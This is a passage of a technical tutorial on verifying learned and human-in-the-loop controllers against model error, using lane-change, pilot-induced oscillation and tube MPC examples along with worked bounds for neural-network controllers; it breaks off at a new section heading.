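# Verifying learned controllers when their models are wrong: formal methods and the problem of human behaviour

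## The controller, its model and the error to be guarded against

A controller is a device or program that repeatedly reads the state of a physical system and chooses the next input to it. Examples include autopilots and the software that doses insulin based on glucose sensor readings. Formally verifying a controller means proving mathematically that the system it controls will never do a specified bad thing, or will do a specified good thing in time. The proof is about equations that never match the physical system exactly, so a useful proof has to cover a range of possible mismatches. Machine learning makes the mismatch harder to bound, and having a person in the system makes it even harder.

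A self-driving car travelling along a motorway at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) has to move one lane to the left. In that lane, 40 metres behind, a human driver approaches at 30 metres per second. Engineers call the physical system under control the plant, which here is the car. The controller is the software that sets the car's steering and acceleration. Together they form a closed loop, in which the software accelerates the car, the car moves, and the software reads the new position and acts again. Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan, in *Formal Techniques for Verification and Testing of Cyber-Physical Systems*, add a model of the environment, which covers whatever affects the loop from outside, such as air turbulence, a diabetic patient's meals or the behaviour of drivers. The human in the left lane is part of this environment, at least to begin with.

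Learning can enter this loop in several places. The policy, the rule that turns states into actions, may be a neural network. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which records a yearly friendly competition between verification tools, includes a benchmark in which a network with a single hidden layer of 500 neurons steers a simple car. The network was trained on the output of a conventional controller. The model of the plant may also be learned from data. In an example from *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the next state equals the present state plus a time step multiplied by a network's output.

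The model of other people may also come from data. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, a dissertation on autonomous cars among human drivers, fits a reward function to recorded driving. A reward function assigns each course of events a number measuring how much an agent wants it. Sadigh's is a weighted sum of features such as the distance to the edge of the road. She models drivers as noisy versions of a rational optimiser, an agent that picks the actions with the highest value under its own reward function.

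### The loop as an equation

One line covers all of these cases:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), with w(t) in W

Here x is the state, u is the controller's action, and f is the model that gives the next state. The disturbance, w, is an input that stands for everything the model gets wrong or leaves out. It must lie in the set W, the error bound, at every step.

For the lane change, two numbers suffice as a state: the gap g between the cars in metres and the closing speed v, which is the human's speed minus the self-driving car's. In steps of a tenth of a second,

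g(t+1) = g(t) − 0.1 · v(t)

v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.1 · (w(t) − u(t))

where u is the acceleration of the self-driving car and w that of the human's car. Putting the human into w is a choice. Sadigh writes the equation with a separate input for the human and keeps w for traffic that does not interact closely with the car, on the ground that people are "not simply a disturbance that needs to be avoided". The simpler form is still the place to start, because most verification methods assume it.

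Let X₀ be the set of starting states, F the failure set (the states that must not occur) and T the horizon, the length of time under study. Fix the controller, so that u(t) = π(x(t)) for some policy π. The verification question is then whether the following statement is true:

For every x(0) in X₀, for every sequence w(0), w(1), … with each term in W, and for every t up to T, x(t) is not in F.

Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan also define verification as a proof over all starting states and all input signals. In place of "never enters F", they allow any true-or-false requirement on the run, such as reaching a goal in time.

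Ordinary testing cannot answer the question because the answer must hold for every sequence of human actions. Even if the human can only brake, hold speed or accelerate at each step, ten seconds of driving (100 steps) allows 3¹⁰⁰ sequences, about 5 × 10⁴⁷, from a single starting state.

The statement is also about the whole loop. A proof that a network's output always stays between two limits covers only the network, and a car can crash even if every command is within those limits. Sasaki and colleagues make the same distinction between their own category, which tests closed loops, and a sister competition on networks alone.

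### How the size of W decides the answer

Let F be the set of states in which the gap is under 25 metres, the distance the self-driving car covers in one second. Suppose that car holds its speed. Whether the lane change is safe then depends only on what the human may do.

UN Regulation 171, on driver-assistance systems, contains an answer of this kind. Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, give its formula for the critical distance, the gap that must exist when the manoeuvre starts:

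critical distance = v · t_r + v² / (2a) + (speed of the car changing lanes) · 1 second

The first term is the distance by which the gap shrinks while the driver behind reacts, and the regulation sets the reaction time t_r at 1.4 seconds. The second is the distance by which it shrinks while that driver brakes at a, set at 3 m/s², until the speeds match. The third is the margin that must remain. With a closing speed of 5 m/s, the sum is 7 + 4.2 + 25, or 36.2 metres, so a manoeuvre that starts with a gap of 40 metres passes.

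Read as an error bound, the regulation assumes a driver who reacts within 1.4 seconds and then brakes at 3 m/s² or harder until the speeds match. (A clock added to the state lets f switch between the two phases, so the general equation still applies.) Other assumptions about the same driver give other verdicts:

| Slowest reaction | Weakest braking | Gap needed | Verdict at 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|
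| 1.0 s | 3 m/s² | 34.2 m | safe |
| 1.4 s | 3 m/s² | 36.2 m | safe |
| 1.4 s | 2 m/s² | 38.3 m | safe |
| 2.5 s | 3 m/s² | 41.7 m | unsafe |
| 1.4 s | 1 m/s² | 44.5 m | unsafe |
| never reacts | none | no gap is enough | unsafe |

Nothing about the self-driving car changes from row to row.

Which row describes real traffic is an empirical question, and it is hard to settle. Mattas and colleagues drove cars with commercial assistance systems on a motorway near Nashville and collected 161 lane changes in front of another of their own vehicles. Both human drivers and assistance systems often changed lanes at less than the critical distance, which American law does not impose. Yet only one assisted lane change made the driver behind brake harder than 3 m/s², as drivers tend to tolerate a short gap for a while rather than brake sharply. The people behind the wheel were safety drivers taking part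 in an experiment, and their reactions are a poor guide to how somebody looking at a phone would react, so the results are weak grounds for calling the regulation too strict. An error bound fitted to this sample could easily be too small.

An aviation benchmark in the report by Sasaki and colleagues shows the same reversal. Once a second, neural networks advise a pilot to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft, and the pilot may choose among several accelerations that fit the advice. For an initial climb rate of −22.5 feet per second, the verification tool CORA proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always takes the middle option. With the same networks and starting states, it found a violation when the pilot always takes the option that brings the aircraft closer together.

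### Reachable sets and the safe set

One of two ways to check safety is to compute the forward reachable set, which contains every state the closed loop can reach from X₀ under any allowed disturbance. If this set does not intersect F, the system is safe. Under the regulation's assumptions, the lane change leaves gaps of 28.8 to 40 metres, all above the 25-metre limit.

The backward reachable set starts from the failure set F instead, and contains the states from which the disturbance can force the system into F whatever the controller does. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The failure set contains the states in which they are already too close, and the backward set contains those from which one aircraft can bring them too close whatever the other does. The states outside the backward set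 form the safe set, where the controller can avoid failure whatever the allowed disturbance does.

The forward calculation applies to one particular controller, while the safe set depends on what any controller could do. Suppose the human holds 30 m/s. From a 40-metre gap, a self-driving car that stays at 25 m/s fails after three seconds. But if the car can accelerate at 1 m/s², it matches the human's speed in five seconds, and the gap shrinks by only 12.5 metres. Every start at 37.5 metres or more is therefore in the safe set, including the 40-metre start from which the first controller fails. If W is enlarged so that the human can accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s², the required gap grows to 50 metres. If the human can accelerate at 1 m/s², they can match the self-driving car's acceleration and keep closing in, so no starting gap is large enough.

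*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2026) defines a state as safe if, for every strategy the disturbance may use to respond to the controller, some control signal keeps the system out of failure. The strategy may use the controller's present action but not its future ones. This gives the disturbance a small advantage, but Bansal and colleagues point out that it does not mean that wind, for example, reacts to the pilot. The proof must hold for every possible disturbance, including the one that happens to be worst for the chosen control.

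They also distinguish a reachable set in the strict sense, which covers the state at exactly the end of the horizon, from a reachable tube, which covers any moment up to then. A safety check has to use the tube. If the human closes to 20 metres in the fourth second and drops back to 30 by the eighth, checking only the eighth second misses the failure.

### Proof, falsification and "unknown"

A verification method is sound if it never declares an unsafe system safe. Exact reachable sets usually have shapes too complicated to compute, so sound tools compute a simpler shape that is certain to contain the exact set. Li and colleagues, for instance, enclose the possible next states in a box. If the box does not overlap the failure set, none of those states is a failure. An overlap is inconclusive, because it may contain no states the system can reach. A crude enclosure of the lane change might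 put the smallest gap at 24 metres instead of the true 28.8, and the proof would fail even though the manoeuvre is safe.

A sound analysis is conservative if it rejects safe systems or actions. The cause can be loose boxes, or an error bound that admits behaviour that never occurs, which a tighter calculation cannot fix. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) describes the contest against a worst-case disturbance as conservative for a related reason, which is that the disturbance has an advantage in information. A bound that leaves out behaviour that does occur is more dangerous. Soundness holds only relative to W, so even a flawless proof does not guarantee safety if the real driver does something outside W.

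Falsification searches for one allowed behaviour that breaks the property, meaning a starting state and a sequence of disturbances that lead to F. Finding one shows that the property does not hold. A failed search is inconclusive, as Deshmukh and Sankaranarayanan stress, and so is a failed search for a proof. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews search methods that need no access to the system's internals, so they can be used where a proof is infeasible.

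Tools therefore return "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". CORA first simulates random runs. If one breaks the property, CORA recomputes that run with sound methods, because simulations have numerical errors. On a spacecraft-docking benchmark, the simulated runs looked stable, but CORA's enclosure grew uncontrollably, so the verdict was "unknown". The successful simulations do not make that verdict a weaker form of "verified".

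A proof is also limited by its horizon. With a human who never brakes and a self-driving car that holds 25 m/s, the gap after two seconds is 30 metres, so a two-second proof succeeds even though the failure comes one second later. Proofs without a time limit usually rest on an invariant, a set that the system never leaves once inside. States with a gap of at least 25 metres and a closing speed of zero or less form an invariant if the human does not speed up and the self-driving car does not slow down. For the backward calculation, *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (2018) uses an infinite-horizon version of the set, which contains the starting states from which the disturbance can eventually force a failure.

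### What a verification claim must state

The quantified statement has four blanks, and a claim means something definite only when all four are full. The simple-car benchmark mentioned earlier fills them as follows:

1. The property: the car reaches a small region around the origin, with its heading within 0.06 of zero and its speed within 0.3 of zero.
2. The starting states: a box that allows each position coordinate to vary by 0.05, and heading and speed by 0.01 each.
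3. The error bound: the car's acceleration differs from the model by at most 0.0001.
4. The horizon: 10 seconds.

CORA verified this in about eight seconds. The claim is complete but very narrow, and a gust of wind would probably invalidate the third item.

Without a stated property, "the lane change is safe" could mean either that the cars never touch or that they keep a one-second margin. From a 30-metre gap, under the regulation's assumptions, the cars never touch, because the human needs only 11.2 metres to match speeds, but they do not keep the one-second margin.

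A tick in a results table can mislead if the table omits the starting states. CORA has a tick, marked with an asterisk, for the problem of balancing a pole on a moving cart. The proof succeeded only after CORA's developers shrank the box of starting states to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3 per cent of the original volume.

A missing error bound is easy to overlook because readers tend to assume a generous one. In the competition's cruise-control benchmark, the car ahead brakes on a fixed command of −2 and the network-driven car behind must keep its distance. CORA verified that it does, but the proof covers only that braking manoeuvre and not a driver ahead who brakes at −3. A claim with no stated W may cover only the case where the model is exactly right.

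Without a stated time horizon, readers cannot tell whether the period the proof covers ends before the danger begins. The benchmark in which the car ahead brakes, for example, runs for five seconds.

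## Linear models with bounded error: robust control

The error bound in the lane-change example limited the human driver's acceleration to a fixed range. Many model errors instead grow with the signal that causes them. If a steering actuator turns the wheels 10 per cent less than it should, the error is 0.1 degrees on a one-degree command and 1 degree on a ten-degree command. Robust control, a branch of control theory that began to develop in the late 1970s, bounds the ratio of such an error to the signal. It is usually used to prove stability, meaning that deviations from the desired state die out instead of growing.

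### An error as a block in the loop

The analysis starts from a nominal model, which is the engineer's best single description of the plant. The model must be linear, so doubling the input doubles the response. When the input to a stable linear system is a sine wave, the output settles into a sine wave of the same frequency, with a different height and a shift in time. The ratio of the output's height to the input's is the gain at that frequency.

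Engineers write such a model as a function P(s), in which 1/s stands for integration over time and exp(−τs) for a delay of τ seconds. To find the response at a frequency of ω radians per second, they set s = jω, where j is the square root of −1. P(jω) is a complex number whose magnitude is the gain and whose angle is the shift.

The real plant differs from P. Multiplicative uncertainty expresses the difference as an unknown block E that sits in series with the model:

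real plant = P(s) · (1 + E(s)), with |E(jω)| ≤ m(ω) at every frequency ω

The function m, called the weight, is this method's error bound. A weight of 0.1 at low frequencies and 2 at high ones describes a model that is accurate to within 10 per cent for slow movements and useless for fast ones. Most weights rise with frequency, because simple models leave out fast effects such as bending and actuator lag. Dividing E by m gives a block whose gain never exceeds 1, hence the textbook term "norm-bounded uncertainty" (the norm here is the largest gain over all frequencies).

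### The small-gain condition

Let L(s) be the open-loop transfer function of the controller and nominal plant in series. When the loop is closed, the transfer function from reference to output is H = L/(1 + L).

Now insert the error block. A signal that leaves E travels round the rest of the loop and returns to E's input multiplied by −H. One circuit therefore multiplies the height of a sine wave by |E| · |H|, which is at most m · |H|. If this product is some number q below 1, a wave of height 1 adds up over all its circuits to at most 1 + q + q² + …, or 1/(1 − q), and it fades once nothing feeds it. The real loop is then stable. The condition is

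m(ω) · |H(jω)| < 1 at every frequency ω

Algebra gives the same result. The real loop can sustain an oscillation only at a frequency where 1 + L(1 + E) = 0. The left side factors into (1 + L)(1 + HE). The first factor is never zero if the nominal loop is stable, and the second is never zero if |HE| is below 1.

The result requires that the nominal loop and the error block each be stable alone, and that the product of their gains not approach 1 as the frequency goes to infinity. George Zames proved the general small-gain theorem in 1966. It also covers blocks that are nonlinear or change over time, with gain defined as the largest ratio of output size to input size over all signals.

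### A worked example: the missing delay

A simple controller corrects an error at a rate proportional to its size. For example, it might turn an aircraft back at k degrees per second for every degree of attitude error. The nominal open loop is k/s, and the closed loop is H = k/(s + k), which is stable for every positive k. On this model, a higher k is always better.

Suppose the real loop acts τ seconds late, so that its open loop is k·exp(−τs)/s. The error block is then E = exp(−τs) − 1. At frequency ω its size is the distance between two points on a circle of radius 1 that lie an angle ωτ apart. A straight line is never longer than the arc, so

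|E(jω)| ≤ ωτ

The gain of the closed loop is |H(jω)| = k/√(ω² + k²). Multiplying the two gives

ωτ · k/√(ω² + k²) = kτ · ω/√(ω² + k²)

The fraction on the right is below 1 at every frequency, so the product is too whenever kτ ≤ 1. (At kτ = 1 the bound creeps up to 1 at very high frequencies, but the true error never exceeds 2 and |H| shrinks to zero there, so the proof still holds.)

The exact stability limit for this loop is also easy to find. A steady oscillation requires k·exp(−jωτ)/(jω) = −1. Matching the magnitudes gives ω = k. The phase lag must total half a turn. The integrator contributes a quarter turn, so the delay must contribute another quarter, which gives ωτ = π/2. The loop is therefore stable exactly when kτ is below π/2, about 1.571.

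For a delay of a quarter of a second, three calculations give three limits:

| Calculation | Condition | Limit on k at τ = 0.25 s |
|---|---|---|
| Small gain, error size ωτ | kτ ≤ 1 | 4 |
| Small gain, exact error size | kτ < 1.48 | 5.9 |
| Exact stability limit | kτ < 1.571 | 6.28 |

The first test rejects every k between 4 and 6.28, although all of these values work, so it is conservative by more than a third. Most of the loss comes from using the simpler ωτ instead of the true error size, 2·|sin(ωτ/2)|. With the true size, the small-gain condition comes within 6 per cent of the exact answer. The rest of the loss arises because the condition does not use the error's angle.

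The rejection is still correct for the set of errors that the analyst wrote down. The bound |E| ≤ ωτ admits E = −τs, which is not a delay but has exactly the permitted size. With that error and k = 5, the loop equation becomes −0.25s + 5 = 0. Its solution is s = 20, so deviations grow as exp(20t), and no sound test could accept k = 5 under this bound. In return, the proof for k below 4 covers more than its author may have intended, including a delay that varies between zero and 0.25 seconds during the run. The limit of 6.28 assumes a constant delay.

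### Several errors at once

Real control loops have more than one error. A car, for example, may have an uncertain actuator and an uncertain camera delay. Treating both as one large, general block would also let the camera's input drive the actuator's error directly, through a path that does not exist in the car.

The structured singular value, written μ, removes such paths. The analyst collects the errors in a matrix E whose only nonzero entries are the errors themselves, along the diagonal, and collects everything else in a matrix M that relates the errors' outputs to their inputs. At each frequency,

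μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest diagonal E for which det(I − ME) = 0)

where det is the determinant, and its being zero means that the loop can sustain an oscillation. If no such E exists, μ is 0. When the weights have scaled every error to a size of at most 1, the loop is stable for all of them together if μ stays below 1 at every frequency. A peak of 0.5 means that all the errors could be almost twice as large as assumed.

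For example, suppose a system has two errors, and the first error's input is 10 times the second error's output, with no path leading back. No loop runs through the errors, so they cannot cause an oscillation however large they are, and μ is 0. The small-gain test on the lumped block allows only errors below 0.1, because the lumped block could also link the first error's input to the second error's output, and a link of size 0.1 would close a loop with a gain of 1.

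μ is hard to compute exactly, so software computes upper and lower bounds on it. An upper bound below 1 proves stability. A lower bound of 1 or more comes with a specific set of errors that destabilises the loop, which is falsification in the sense used earlier. Otherwise, the result is "unknown". Page (1996), in *A Unified Method to Predict Pilot-Induced Oscillations*, puts the gap between the two bounds at under 15 per cent for most practical systems.

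Checking errors one at a time can miss combinations that cause instability. American aviation regulations specify a gain margin and a phase margin, which measure how far the loop's gain or phase can change on its own before stability is lost. *Stability Margins of Neural Network Controllers* (Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler, 2024) points out that a system with large margins of both kinds can still lose stability when gain and phase change together by a tiny amount. The paper uses the disk margin, which lets both vary at once. A symmetric disk margin of 2/3 guarantees stability for any gain between half and double the nominal value, and for many combined changes of gain and phase.

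### The same loop with a pilot in it

The delayed loop in the worked example is also one of the best-known models of human behaviour in engineering. In the 1960s Duane McRuer and his colleagues found that pilots adapt to the aircraft they fly. A pilot who gets a sluggish aircraft anticipates more, and one who gets a twitchy aircraft holds back, so that pilot and aircraft together behave in much the same way each time. In the notation of *A Control Theoretical Adaptive Human Pilot Model* (2020), the open loop of pilot and plant is

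ω_c · exp(−τs)/s

This is the crossover model. The crossover frequency ω_c, at which the open loop has a gain of 1, replaces k. The effective delay τ includes transport delays and the lag of nerves and muscles. The formula fits only near the crossover frequency, so a proof that needs a bound at every frequency has to add a weight to cover the others.

The limit kτ < π/2 now applies to a pilot. If the effective delay is 0.25 seconds and the pilot reacts to errors with a gain of 3, kτ is 0.75, well below the limit. If the same pilot tenses up close to the runway and doubles that gain, kτ rises to 1.5, just short of the limit. A little more gain or delay produces an oscillation with a period of about one second, in which each delayed correction makes the next error worse. For a range of pilots, the product of the highest gain and the longest delay has to stay below π/2.

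Engineers call this a pilot-induced oscillation. Page describes a 1961 speed-record attempt in which an F-4H fighter began to pitch up and down at Mach 1.1. Within three cycles, which took less than two seconds, the load swung between −4 and +14 g. The aircraft broke up and the pilot died.

Page's dissertation uses a μ calculation to predict such events. One uncertain block represents the pilot's gain. Another represents an actuator's rate limit, since a control surface that cannot move fast enough acts as though its gain had dropped. Page tested the method on two configurations of a research aircraft whose handling engineers could alter in flight. For H2-1, the calculation guaranteed stability as long as the pilot's gain rose, and the actuator's effective gain fell, by less than 56 per cent. For H2-5, whose control system added a one-second lag, the limit was 8 per cent. Test pilots had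 given H2-1 an average oscillation rating of 1.0 and H2-5 an average of 4.4, where anything above 2 counts as prone to oscillation. The calculation ranks the two correctly, but two configurations are a small sample, and Page chose the pilot parameters by a published rule instead of measuring them.

The M2-F2, an unpowered research craft, was a harder case. It rolled violently from side to side on three of its sixteen flights, and the last of these episodes contributed to a crash landing. Page found that the pilot's gain could rise by at least 60.9 per cent before stability was at risk. A direct calculation, which is feasible when only one number varies, gave 63.2 per cent, so the μ bound was only slightly conservative. When the linkage between ailerons and rudder was also uncertain, the guarantee shrank to a 40 per cent rise in pilot gain together with a 9 per cent drop in the linkage ratio.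 The pilot's delay was fixed at 0.2 seconds throughout, so none of these margins covers a slower pilot.

A margin also doesn't describe what happens beyond it. To find that out, Page used a separate, approximate method to search for self-sustaining oscillations, and obtained the amplitude and frequency that the M2-F2 had shown in flight. This match is weaker evidence than a forecast would have been, because the analysis came decades after the flights. Amato, Iervolino and colleagues also treat the nonlinear element as an uncertain parameter in *A robust stability analysis approach for prediction of pilot in the loop oscillations* (2015), first presented at a 1999 conference. They hold the parameter constant to look for sustained oscillations, and let it vary over time to prove that the original nonlinear system settles. Their test case is an oscillation of the X-15 rocket plane just before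 touchdown.

This approach works because the analyst knows what the pilot is trying to do. In the M2-F2 study, the pilot holds a commanded bank angle, and the pilot model minimises the squared bank-angle error plus a penalty on fast stick movements. That sum is a known reward function with its sign reversed. The analyst can also compute the error the pilot responds to, and is uncertain only about how strongly and how late the pilot responds. A norm-bounded block can represent uncertainty in both this gain and this delay. The argument does not extend to people who choose their own goals.

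### Keeping a margin around the plan

A stability proof guarantees that deviations die out, but a car can leave its lane before they do. Model-predictive control (MPC) plans within limits such as the lane's edges. At every step, the controller uses its model to plan the best sequence of actions over a short horizon, carries out only the first, then measures the new state and plans again. Tube MPC plans inside tighter limits, which guarantees that the system stays within the real ones despite bounded model error.

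Let x be a car's distance from the lane centre in metres, with

x(t+1) = x(t) + u(t) + w(t), |w(t)| ≤ 0.1

The planner ignores w and produces a planned path. Let e be the gap between the real position and the planned one. If the car simply executed the planned actions, e could grow by 0.1 at every step and reach a full metre after ten. The controller therefore subtracts 0.5e from each planned action, which leaves

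e(t+1) = 0.5e(t) + w(t)

If |e| is at most 0.2 now, it is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 at the next step, and therefore at every later step. Starting from e = 0, the bound grows through 0.1, 0.15 and 0.175 towards 0.2. The tube is the band that extends 0.2 to either side of the planned path, and the real car never leaves it.

If the car must stay within 1 metre of the centre, the planned path must therefore stay within 0.8 metres. If the steering can move the car by at most 0.3 metres per step, the plan may use only 0.2, because corrections can take up the other 0.1. A larger error bound leaves the plan less room. At |w| ≤ 0.5 the tube fills the lane, and beyond that no plan exists, even if the real disturbance never comes near its bound.

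*Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez et al., 2011) adds machine learning to this scheme by giving the controller two models of the same plant. The controller runs each candidate sequence of actions through both. It uses a learned model, which can be of any kind and can change as data arrive, to predict how well the sequence will perform, and the fixed linear model with its bounded error to determine whether the sequence is allowed.

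Suppose a steady crosswind pushes the car 0.08 metres to the right at every step. The linear model only bounds the push between −0.1 and 0.1 metres. Once the learned model predicts the push accurately, the planner steers into the wind and the ride improves. If the learned model wrongly predicts a push of half a metre to the left, the car may drive poorly, but every plan must still stay within the tightened limits.

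The guarantee requires the last state of each plan to lie, with room for the tube, in an invariant set where a fixed linear feedback respects all limits forever. After one step, the controller can always make a new plan by dropping the first action of the old one and appending the action given by this feedback. The new plan is valid for any disturbance within the bound. So if a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step.

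Aswani and colleagues decided against also using the learned model in the constraints because it may be poor and because its worst-case error can exceed that of the simple model, which would require a wider tube. They call the assumption of bounded error unrestrictive, since any continuous error is bounded when states and actions are. This shows that a bound exists but doesn't give its size, which they suggest estimating from the residuals of the model fit.

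The same methods can supervise a controller trained by someone else. In *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018) take the action that a learned controller proposes and check whether a robust plan can still lead to a known safe set afterwards. The program applies the action if such a plan exists and otherwise changes it as little as necessary. This runtime check, called a safety filter, requires no analysis of the controller's network.

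### Neural networks as bounded errors

When the network itself is the controller, a proof about the closed loop has to deal with its nonlinearity. The trick is to treat each neuron as one more uncertain block. Take the common activation function tanh, with input p and output q = tanh(p). Its graph lies between the horizontal axis and the line q = p, so every pair satisfies

q · (p − q) ≥ 0

This is a quadratic constraint. It replaces the exact curve with a region that contains the curve, and the rest of the network is linear.

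To prove stability, the analyst looks for a function V(x) = xᵀPx, a kind of energy, that falls at every step. The search asks for a matrix P and a number λ ≥ 0 such that

V(next state) − V(present state) + λ · q · (p − q) < 0

for every nonzero combination of x and q. For the real neuron the last term is never negative, so V must fall. With many neurons there is one λ for each. The condition is a linear matrix inequality, and standard convex optimisation software either finds a solution or reports that there is none.

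The region between the two lines is often too large to prove stability. Consider the plant x(t+1) = 1.1x(t) − 0.5q(t) with q = tanh(x). The constraint allows q = 0, in which case x grows by 10 per cent per step, so stability can't be proved. If |x| stays below 1, however, q lies between 0.76x and x, and each step multiplies x by a factor between 0.6 and 0.72. The proof then succeeds, but only for starting states in that range.

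*Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Yin, Seiler and Arcak, 2020) applies this to a car travelling at 28 metres per second. A neural network with two layers of 32 tanh neurons, trained by reinforcement learning, steers the car. The analysis models the error in the steering command as an unknown linear block with a gain of at most 0.1, and the steering angle saturates at 30 degrees. For a straight road, the calculation gives an ellipsoid of starting positions, headings and their rates of change from which the car returns to its equilibrium path under every allowed steering error. This guarantee has no time limit.

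They then added a second family of constraints, which tie each neuron's output at one step to its output at the next. The determinant they use to compare regions rose from 3.2 × 10⁵ to 1.1 × 10⁶. The volume of an ellipsoid scales with the square root of that determinant, so the certified region became about 1.85 times as large. The car and its network were the same in both runs, so the gain came from the better description of the neurons. The new constraints require an extra state variable for each neuron and a longer computation. *Integral Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU* (Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues, 2026) derives new constraints across time for ReLU, the activation function that outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged.

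Certifying a finished controller is easier than designing one with a certificate. *Implicit Neural Networks as Static Controllers* (2026) notes that the conditions are convex for a fixed controller and a fixed rate of decay, but not when the network's weights are also unknowns. Junnarkar, Arcak and Seiler therefore alternate between a training step that improves the reward and a step that replaces the network with a nearby one that has a certified disk margin.

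Network size was long the main obstacle, because the matrix inequality grows with the total number of neurons. Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) report in *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* that the full method ran out of memory on a laptop at 80 layers of 50 neurons. Their new method splits the problem so that the size of the part involving the plant depends only on the widths of the last two layers, and it certified networks of 5,000 layers.

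They also measured what each shortcut costs. In a spacecraft-docking example, a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons corrects a conventional controller, and each thruster's gain may be off by 5 per cent. The quantity to bound is how strongly thrust disturbances affect the spacecraft's position and velocity. The full method proves a gain of at most 1.15, and the new one 1.23. Small gain, which reduces the entire network to a single number, proves 1.79. All three bounds are sound, but the last overstates the spacecraft's sensitivity by at least 56 per cent. (The dynamics come from the docking benchmark mentioned earlier, but the controller and the property are different.)

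Another way to reduce conservatism is to use quadratic constraints only for the unknown model error, as Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) do in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*. They analyse the network and the known nonlinear dynamics with α,β-CROWN, a program that splits the state space into boxes and bounds the functions on each, much as tools for nonlinear reachable sets do. In two simulated examples, the certified regions were up to 78 times as large as those from a matrix inequality. Part of that gain comes from training, which used counterexamples to enlarge the region.

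### When the error bound is wrong

A weight fitted to too little data can easily be too small. Suppose an engineer measures the delay of ten pilots, finds a maximum of 0.15 seconds and sets m(ω) = 0.15ω. A gain of k = 6 passes the small-gain test with kτ = 0.9. If a tired pilot with a delay of 0.3 seconds then takes over, kτ rises to 1.8 and the oscillations grow. If delays are independent draws from one distribution, the next pilot has a one in eleven chance of being slower than all ten.

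The calculation cannot reveal the mistake because it uses m as a given. Newer methods that work from recorded data instead of a model have the same limitation. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) proves stability for every system consistent with a set of noisy measurements, provided that the noise lies within an assumed bound. Such assumptions have to be checked outside the proof. An engineer can record new runs, compute the ratio of model error to input at each frequency and plot it against the weight. The guarantee no longer applies if any point lies above the curve, and a weight that only just covers the data used to fit it is a warning sign.

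The second misuse concerns errors that have no finite gain. Some pilots in a severe oscillation push the stick from one stop to the other, and Page mentions a model of this in which the output has a fixed size and the error determines only its sign. Suppose the aircraft turns at 2 degrees per second in whichever direction reduces the error. For errors of 2 degrees or more, the ratio of output to input is at most 1, so an engineer who tests only with large errors will measure a modest gain. With that gain and a delay of 0.25 seconds, the small-gain condition holds easily. But at an error of 0.01 degrees the ratio is 200, and it grows without limit as the error shrinks. The real loop never settles and overshoots by half a degree each way, once a second.

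A small oscillation that persists in a system with a stability certificate is therefore a reason to look for a relay, a sticking valve or a constant offset. The theorems of Yin and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the uncertain block gives zero output for zero input, which excludes such errors. An offset of known maximum size belongs in the additive disturbance w, where a tube can contain it.

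## Neural-network controllers: computing every state the system can reach

Quadratic constraints can prove that a network-driven car settles back onto its path, but many requirements involve a deadline or an obstacle. A robot may have to reach its goal within six seconds without touching a box. To check such requirements, most tools compute the forward reachable set directly. They enclose the starting states in a simple shape, bound every command the network can give for those states, use the plant's equations to bound the states that follow, and repeat until the end of the time horizon.

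### One step by hand

Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s and starts up to 1 metre from the centre of its lane. Let x be its offset to the left in metres. Once a second, a network with two neurons sets the car's heading u in radians, and the car keeps that heading until the next command:

u = 0.04 · (ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x))

Together the neurons compute u = −0.04x, so a car that is 1 metre too far left heads 0.04 radians to the right. A second later the offset is

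x(t+1) = x(t) + 20 · sin(u(t))

which is almost exactly 0.2 · x(t). From the interval [−1, 1], the car therefore reaches [−0.2, 0.2]. Since the true answer is known here, it is easy to see how much each method loses.

Interval arithmetic is the crudest method. For x in [−1, 1], each neuron's output lies in [0, 1], so u lies in [−0.04, 0.04] and 20 · sin(u) lies in [−0.8, 0.8]. Adding this to x gives [−1.8, 1.8], which is sound but nine times too wide. The interval for u does not record which x produced which command, so the result includes a car that is 1 metre to the left and steers further left, which this network never does.

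Linear relaxation keeps that information by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. For a neuron whose input z lies between a and b, Li and colleagues give these formulas:

- If b ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0.
- If a ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z.
- If a < 0 < b, then αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ b(z − a)/(b − a), for any α from 0 to 1.

In the last case, the upper line joins the two ends of the neuron's bent graph, and the lower line passes through the bend with a slope α that the tool can set. For inputs z in [−1, 1] and α = 0.75, the neuron's output lies between 0.75z and 0.5(z + 1).

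The tool then works backwards from the output. To bound u from above, it uses the upper line for ReLU(−x), which enters with a plus sign, and the lower line for ReLU(x), which enters with a minus sign:

u ≤ 0.04 · (0.5(1 − x) − 0.75x) = 0.02 − 0.05x

Swapping the lines gives u ≥ −0.02 − 0.05x. So 20u lies within 0.4 of −x, and x + 20u lies in [−0.4, 0.4]. This range is twice as wide as the true one but less than a quarter as wide as the interval result. For networks with more layers, the tool repeats the substitution until the bounds depend only on the network's input.

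The result depends on the slope α. With α = 0, the same calculation gives [−1, 1], which suggests that the controller makes no progress. The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to a procedure that optimises these slopes.

### Through the plant

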